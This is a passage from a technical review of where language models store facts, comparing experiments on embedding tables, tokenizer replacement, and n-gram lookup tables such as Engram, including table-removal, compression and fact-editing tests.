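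The finished model did nearly as well in English as one trained normally, scoring 85.1 against 86.1 on the sentence-comparison task and 78.3 against 78.9 on questions about a supplied passage. The body can evidently learn these skills without one stable set of embeddings.

This doesn't show where the model stored its facts. It trained on about two million sequences of text between resets, which may be enough to put a good deal of information back into the embedding table. The tests also supply all the information needed to answer them.

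In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues treated English as if it were a new language. They froze the body of a normally trained English model and relearned the English embeddings from samples of 1,000 to 10 billion tokens. With large samples, accuracy on the sentence-comparison task was close to 80%. Below about 10 million tokens, it dropped steeply to around 35%, roughly the level of guessing.

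A closed-book test of these relearned models could help show whether facts are stored in the body or the embedding table. A model can learn how words are used from a modest sample of English, but the sample contains only a fraction of the facts in the full training text. If the model could still recall facts that its sample never mentions, they would have to come from the body. If recall depended on which facts were in the sample, that would be evidence that the table stores them.

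### Replacement tables made from the old one

More recent work replaces a model's tokenizer, usually to make the model more efficient in a particular language. The new tokenizer has a different vocabulary, so the embedding and output tables need new rows. Most methods compute these rows from the old ones, which is practical but makes the experiments weaker tests of whether the tables store facts.

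*ReTok* (2024) replaces a model's tokenizer in a way that leaves the location of its facts unclear. It copies the old rows for tokens that are in both vocabularies into the new input and output tables. For each remaining token, it splits the token with the old tokenizer and averages the rows of the pieces. It then trains only the two tables, keeping the body fixed to prevent forgetting. A copied row for "France" contains everything the old one did, so if the model still names France's capital correctly, the fact could be in the tables or in the body.

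*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) avoids training altogether. It borrows from a second model, the donor, which already has a row for the new token. The method describes the donor's row as a weighted sum of a few other rows in the donor's table,

donor row ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ

where a₁ to aₖ belong to tokens that both models have. It then applies the same weights to the other model's rows for those tokens:

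new row = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₖbₖ

Every new row is thus a mixture of old ones, and any facts in the old rows can carry over in part.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used this method to give three small Qwen3 models a tokenizer made for Portuguese. This shrank their vocabulary from 151,000 to 49,000 tokens and removed about 68% of the embedding parameters. The models kept much of their performance on a set of harder benchmarks but got worse on an easier set that depends more on predicting text well. Many of the removed rows were probably for other languages and scripts, which Portuguese benchmarks would never use, so the results don't show that most of the embedding table held nothing important.

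A model can switch to a tokenizer that shares little of its vocabulary and still keep most of its benchmark performance. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Pythia kept 98.3% of its performance after switching to Gemma's tokenizer, although only 6.23% of the vocabulary overlaps. Pythia kept 99.4% with LLaMA 3's tokenizer and 96.2% with Llama 2's, which has a smaller vocabulary. The paper suggests that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia's loss of 75 million embedding parameters may explain the lower Llama 2 score. That would be consistent with the embedding table holding useful knowledge, but a smaller vocabulary also splits text into more tokens, so the body of the model has more to process.

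*TokAlign++* also chooses starting values for the new tables by aligning the new tokens with old ones. For Gemma's tokenizer, better starting values cut the loss at the first training step from 9.5 to 4.1, so the new rows already contained much of what the body needs before any training.

*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) trains a hypernetwork, a separate network that predicts embeddings for any tokenizer. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) improved the hypernetwork's training by making it imitate the original model's behaviour instead of just predicting text. For a model switched to Mistral's tokenizer, this raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 67.5 to 74.0. A low score after replacement can therefore be due to poorly fitting embeddings. A high score is also ambiguous, because a hypernetwork that imitates the original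 model might learn some of its facts.

### Embeddings made from pictures of letters

A model can also work without ever learning input embeddings. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes language models whose input vectors come from the visual shapes of Unicode characters and stay fixed throughout training. A word's vector reflects how the word looks, so the vector for "France" should be close to the one for "Prance" but not the one for "Paris".

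The models nevertheless learned to handle language, and the paper concludes that meaning "is not a property of the embedding matrix" but arises in the layers above it. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that meaning doesn't have to be in the input table. A table that is trained might still hold meaning, and probes of Llama 2 and other ordinary models suggest that it does.

The same applies to facts. The shape of the word "France" gives no information about the country's capital, so any such fact these models learned must be in the body or in a trained output table. This agrees with the results from small models that learned random facts with frozen random embeddings.

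### Training only the tables

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding and output layers, including the embeddings that mark each token's position, and left the layers in between at their random starting values. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the model learned to add ten-digit numbers and to find a marked item in a list, with perfect accuracy on both tasks.

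Their memorisation test is more relevant to facts. The models received two whole numbers from 1 to 512 and had to give a third that the researchers assigned to that pair at random. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, and each answer takes 9 bits to specify. The models had two layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

| | Everything trained | Only the tables trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
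| Pairs memorised | 80.54% | 4.53% |
| Bits per trainable parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

Training the body as well as the tables gave the model about 2.5 times as many trainable parameters, but it memorised about 18 times as many pairs, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. With only the tables trained, the model still beat the 0.2% expected from guessing, so the tables did store something, but only a seventh as much per parameter as the fully trained model.

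In Zhong and Andreas's memorisation tasks, the embedding tables of a model with a random body held very little compared with what the whole model could learn. This result gives little support to their conclusion that embeddings can hold much of a model's "knowledge" in such tasks.

The test is also hard for tables because no row belongs to a pair of numbers, and the row for 37 appears in hundreds of pairs with unrelated answers. The body has to combine two rows into something specific to the pair, and a random body can do this only arbitrarily. By contrast, in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, where tables held nearly all the facts, every subject had its own row and training shaped the body to read it.

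Most names in Llama 2 resemble the pairs of numbers in that they span several common tokens. The poor result with a random body therefore suggests that tables are a bad place to store facts about people with such names. The result is less relevant to single-token names such as "France".

Results on ordinary text were similar. One model had about 10 million trainable parameters in its embedding and output layers, while the layers between them were kept random. On simple children's stories, it predicted text only about as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million parameters. The sentences it wrote were mostly grammatical but made little sense together.

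### The experiments side by side

| Intervention | Result | What it shows about storage | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always train both tables and a few layers (Pan and colleagues) | MMLU about the same as with LoRA or full fine-tuning | Little, since no run isolates the tables | Whether trained tables protect recall |
| Freeze the input table and lowest layers (Zheng and colleagues) | More old answers survive, and the model learns nearly all the new ones | New facts can go outside the input table | The effect of freezing a table alone |
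| Remove one direction from each change to the body (Palit and colleagues) | Most lost recall returns | Changes to the body caused most of the loss | Whether the body held the facts |
| Continue pretraining with LoRA on the body (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*) | Matches full training when the corrections are large enough | The body can probably absorb new facts by itself | Free recall, as opposed to recognition |
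| Learn new embeddings for a frozen body (Artetxe and colleagues) | Skills carry over to new languages | The body holds general language skills | Whether facts carry over |
| Reset the embeddings every 1,000 updates (Chen and colleagues) | English scores drop by about a point or less | The body can learn these skills without stable embeddings | Where the facts are, since the table can relearn them |
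| Replace the vocabulary using old rows (*TokAlign++*) | Pythia keeps about 96% to 99% of its performance | Very little, since the new rows inherit old content | Whether the body alone would keep the facts |
| Fix the input vectors to character shapes (*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*) | The model still learns language | Meaning needn't be in the input table | Where ordinary models store it |
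| Train only the tables around a random body (Zhong and Andreas) | 4.53% of pairs memorised, against 80.54% | Tables store facts about combinations of tokens poorly without a trained body | What tables hold when each entity has its own row |

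## What happens when a model is given large lookup tables for facts?

An ordinary token embedding table has no row for most people, places and works, because their names span several tokens. Several models from 2026 have extra tables with rows for short sequences of tokens, so a phrase like "Alexander the Great" can have its own rows. When researchers switch these tables off, the models lose many facts, especially about obscure subjects.

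### How Engram looks up a phrase

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced one such design, Engram, in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a lookup could replace much of the computation that early layers use to identify a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales".

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which cuts the vocabulary from about 128,000 to about 99,000. That still allows roughly 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, far too many to give each a row, so Engram uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence of tokens into a row number. Two phrases can get the same row number by accident, so Engram applies eight hash functions to the pair and eight to the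 triple, each with its own table. Phrases that share a row in one table are very unlikely to share rows in all the others. Engram then joins the 16 rows into one vector, m.

The same phrase always produces the same m, whether or not it is useful in the current text. The model therefore computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the hidden state h at that position:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K m) / √d )

Here W_K is a trained matrix, d is the width of the hidden state, norm rescales a vector to a standard length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A second trained matrix, W_V, converts m into a form the body can use, and the model adds α W_V m to the hidden state. A small extra step mixes in results from a few earlier positions.

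Because of the rescaling, the gate depends on the angle θ between the two vectors. If we leave out the learned scale factors, the gate equals σ(√d cos θ). With d = 2,560, as in the main experiments, √d is about 51. The gate is 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles, but a cosine of 0.05 raises it to 0.93 and −0.05 lowers it to 0.07.

The main model has 30 layers, and the tables feed only layers 2 and 15. The ordinary token embeddings and the LM head are unchanged. If MLP layers are key-value memories, they have to compare each input with every key, whereas Engram computes its row numbers directly from the tokens. The tables can therefore grow with almost no extra computation. They can also be stored in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processor, because the row numbers can be computed before the rows are needed. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed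 text processing by at most 2.8%.

Engram only partly identifies a name. At "Wales", it looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", so its rows can supply the title but not which princess the text is about, and attention still has to supply "Diana". The gates also open for set phrases such as "By the way", so the tables hold common wording as well as names.

### Swapping experts for tables

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The standard model chose from 72 experts per layer. The Engram model chose from only 55, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for lookup tables. Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had larger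 tables and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

| Test | No tables | 5.7 billion in tables | 18.5 billion in tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

In the matched comparison, performance improved by 5.0 points on reasoning and by 1.9 and 0.2 points on the two tests of unprompted recall. MMLU results are harder to interpret because the questions require both knowledge and reasoning.

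The tables may hold many facts even though recall improved only slightly, because the experts they replaced could store facts too. If tables and experts store facts about equally well, replacing one with the other should leave the total nearly unchanged. Adding another 12.8 billion parameters to the tables raised the PopQA score by 1.8 points and the TriviaQA score by 1.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger tables needed more training.

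They attribute the gain in reasoning to the lookup sparing the early layers from assembling common phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. To test this, they applied the LM head to the hidden state after each layer and found that the Engram models' predictions approached their final form in earlier layers. They also compared how the two 26.7-billion-parameter models represent named entities, and found that layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the standard one. In a smaller model, a single set of tables helped most at layer 2 and less when they moved it deeper, as one would expect if it takes over work from the early layers.

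The lookup may also free up attention for distant text. After further training on long documents, the Engram model found 97.0% of the items in one search task, compared with 84.2% for the standard model. These results fit the explanation that the saved layers produced the higher reasoning scores, but they don't show it directly.

Lookup tables can't fully replace the body of the model. Cheng and colleagues tested models of about 6 and 10 billion parameters, varying how the parameters not used for a given token were divided between tables and experts. The models predicted best with 20% to 25% of these parameters in tables, and worse when more were moved there.

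### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the tables contribute to a trained model by setting only the tables' output to zero. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, which supply the relevant text. The researchers conclude that Engram, the table module, is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge held in the model's parameters.

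They also caution that the model never trained to run without its tables, so removing them may disrupt it in other ways. The size of the drop suggests that this matters. If the 26.7-billion-parameter model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, it would score about 15, while an ordinary 4.1-billion-parameter model they trained on the same data scored 33.0. The Engram model still has about 21 billion parameters without its tables, so either training put most of the facts in the tables, or the rest of the model holds facts that it can't retrieve without them.

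In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish texts printed before 1918, with and without Chorus, a similar set of tables that roughly doubled the number of parameters. He then gave the models a 688-question quiz and repeated it with the table rows for token sequences set to zero.

| Model size without tables | Trained without tables | Trained with tables | Same model, rows set to zero |
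|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 47 million | 12.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 107 million | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
| 204 million | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

In the largest model, zeroing the table rows cut the score by nearly three quarters, although a model trained without tables scored almost as high as the intact one. The facts may well have been in the tables, but a removal test measures how much a trained model depends on its tables, which can be far more than they add to its factual knowledge. The tables gave a clear gain only at 107 million parameters, and that gain may be partly due to chance, since two training runs of the plain model at that size also differed noticeably.

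Removing lookup tables can sharply lower scores on tasks other than recalling facts. *STAPLE* (2026) adds tables to 12 layers of an already trained model, with one row per token in each, much like the extra tables in Gemma 4 E2B. Removing all 12 lowered scores by 31 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 23 to 27 points on two programming tests, but by only 7 points on MMLU. The difference may be partly due to the test formats, because one wrong token can spoil a calculation, while lucky guesses still earn points on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU. As with Engram, the remaining weights had adapted to the tables during training.

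### Obscure names in released models

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tables with 196 billion parameters. They are again in the second and fifteenth layers, and they now also cover sequences of four tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar set of tables at layer 2, with about 51 billion parameters. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables of both models to zero.

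| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

Without the tables, the DeepSeek model lost about 70% of its PopQA score and the Qwen model about a third. According to Chen and colleagues, the DeepSeek model's answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Both models kept more than four fifths of their TriviaQA scores, so their bodies can supply most of the better-known facts on their own. The loss on TriviaQA was much larger in the original Engram test. The released models may have lost less because they learned common facts in the body as well as in the tables, but nobody has tested this explanation.

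Compressing the tables avoids much of the disruption caused by removing them entirely. To save memory, Chen and colleagues stored each number in the DeepSeek tables in about one bit instead of eight. The model still received a rough version of every row, but its PopQA score fell from 52.4 to 48.5. The drop was 6.2 points for the quarter of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 1.5 points for the quarter with the most.

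They then applied the coarse numbers to one part of the lookup at a time. All of the loss came from using them for the content that the gates let through, and none from using them to compute the gates. So the fine detail in the rows matters to the answers, most of all for obscure subjects.

One PopQA question asks who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with the full tables, but answered Ellen Gilchrist with the coarse ones. The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Those three tokens ended sequences that occurred at most about 15 times in a sample of 115 million tokens.

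### Rewriting facts in the rows

If the rows supply facts, changing the rows should change the model's answers. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with tables for token sequences, by changing only those tables.

The main difficulty is that the model looks up wording, not facts. For a one-token name such as "France", the two-token sequence might be "of France" in one question and "in France" in another, and each has its own rows. Cai and colleagues therefore had the model write several versions of each statement. They searched for a single change, δ, to the looked-up vector that would produce the new answer in all of them. Finally, they calculated a change uⱼ for each row j by minimising

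Σ |(sum of uⱼ over the rows a wording uses) − δ|² + Σ λⱼ |uⱼ|²

The first sum runs over all wordings and edits, each with its own δ, and makes the row changes add up to the right total. The second sum runs over rows and keeps the changes small. The weight λⱼ is larger for short or common sequences because many unrelated texts use their rows.

After 2,000 edits based on false statements from CounterFact, the model favoured the new answer over the old one in 99.5% of cases with the original wording and 97.0% with new wordings. The score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2. A method that edits the experts instead did as well on the original wordings but reached only 67.1% on new ones, and its score on unrelated facts was 63.5. When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes belonging to a fact, the model went back to favouring the old answer on average. Switching off the same number of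 other changes did not have this effect.

About 2% of the new wordings used none of the changed rows, and these accounted for half the failures on new wordings. Niu and colleagues found a similar weakness in edits to MLP layers.

As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show where the old answer was stored. The experiment with coarse numbers is better evidence about where the original facts were stored, because it added no new facts.

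### Rows from another model

The rows of a lookup table can come from a different model than the one that uses them. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens and ran them through a larger, already trained model. They saved its hidden state at the last token of each sequence as a fixed row. A new model learned to use these rows during training, with Engram as a fallback for other sequences.

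With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, this model averaged 53.9 on nine tests, compared with 52.4 for Engram and 52.0 for a model without tables. The rows evidently transferred something useful from the larger model. But the tests cover reasoning, reading and predicting words, and none requires the model to recall facts without a list of options or a supporting text. A better way to test whether the rows transferred facts would be to ask the new model about people who appear in the larger model's training data but not in its own.

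Adding tables to an already trained model has had mixed results. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, attached Engram-style tables to two Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. On questions about laboratory protocols, the test closest to factual recall, accuracy rose from 46% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 60% for Qwen3-8B. On a test of understanding molecules, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63% to 56%. These tasks also require reasoning, so the scores don't measure how many facts the tables hold, but they do show that adding a table can make a model worse at some tasks.

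### Using ordinary embeddings as the memory

Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, tried something similar with no new table and no training. Their method averages the model's own token embeddings over the last two tokens and over the last three. In a few chosen layers, it adds

λ [max(0, cos(h, g₂)) g₂ + max(0, cos(h, g₃)) g₃]

to the hidden state h, where g₂ and g₃ are the two averages and λ is a fixed scale. An average that points away from the hidden state adds nothing.

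Adding the ordinary embeddings a second time did almost nothing for factual recall. PopQA scores rose by 0 to 0.3 points across six Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. The embeddings could still contain facts, because the body already receives them at layer 0 and may have extracted whatever it can use. The largest gain was 6.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, where Qwen3-1.7B rose from 26.8 to 33.3 and guessing gives about 25.

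The results from DeepSeek and Qwen show that embedding tables can become a main store of facts, at least about obscure subjects, when designers build them for lookup and train the body to use them. These results don't show that the ordinary token embeddings of a model like Llama 2 store facts in the same way. The DeepSeek tables have about 750 times as many parameters as Llama 2-7B's embedding and output tables together. They also have rows for whole names and phrases, which makes them more like the embedding tables of the small models with geometric memory, where every subject had its own row.

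The removal tests are also slight evidence against the ordinary tables as a store of facts. After Chen and colleagues zeroed the Engram tables, the DeepSeek model still had its token embeddings and LM head, but it could no longer answer most of the PopQA questions it had got right. Any facts in those two remaining tables were not enough to make up for the loss. But training may put fewer facts into the ordinary tables when a model also has larger ones, so the result might not apply to Llama 2.
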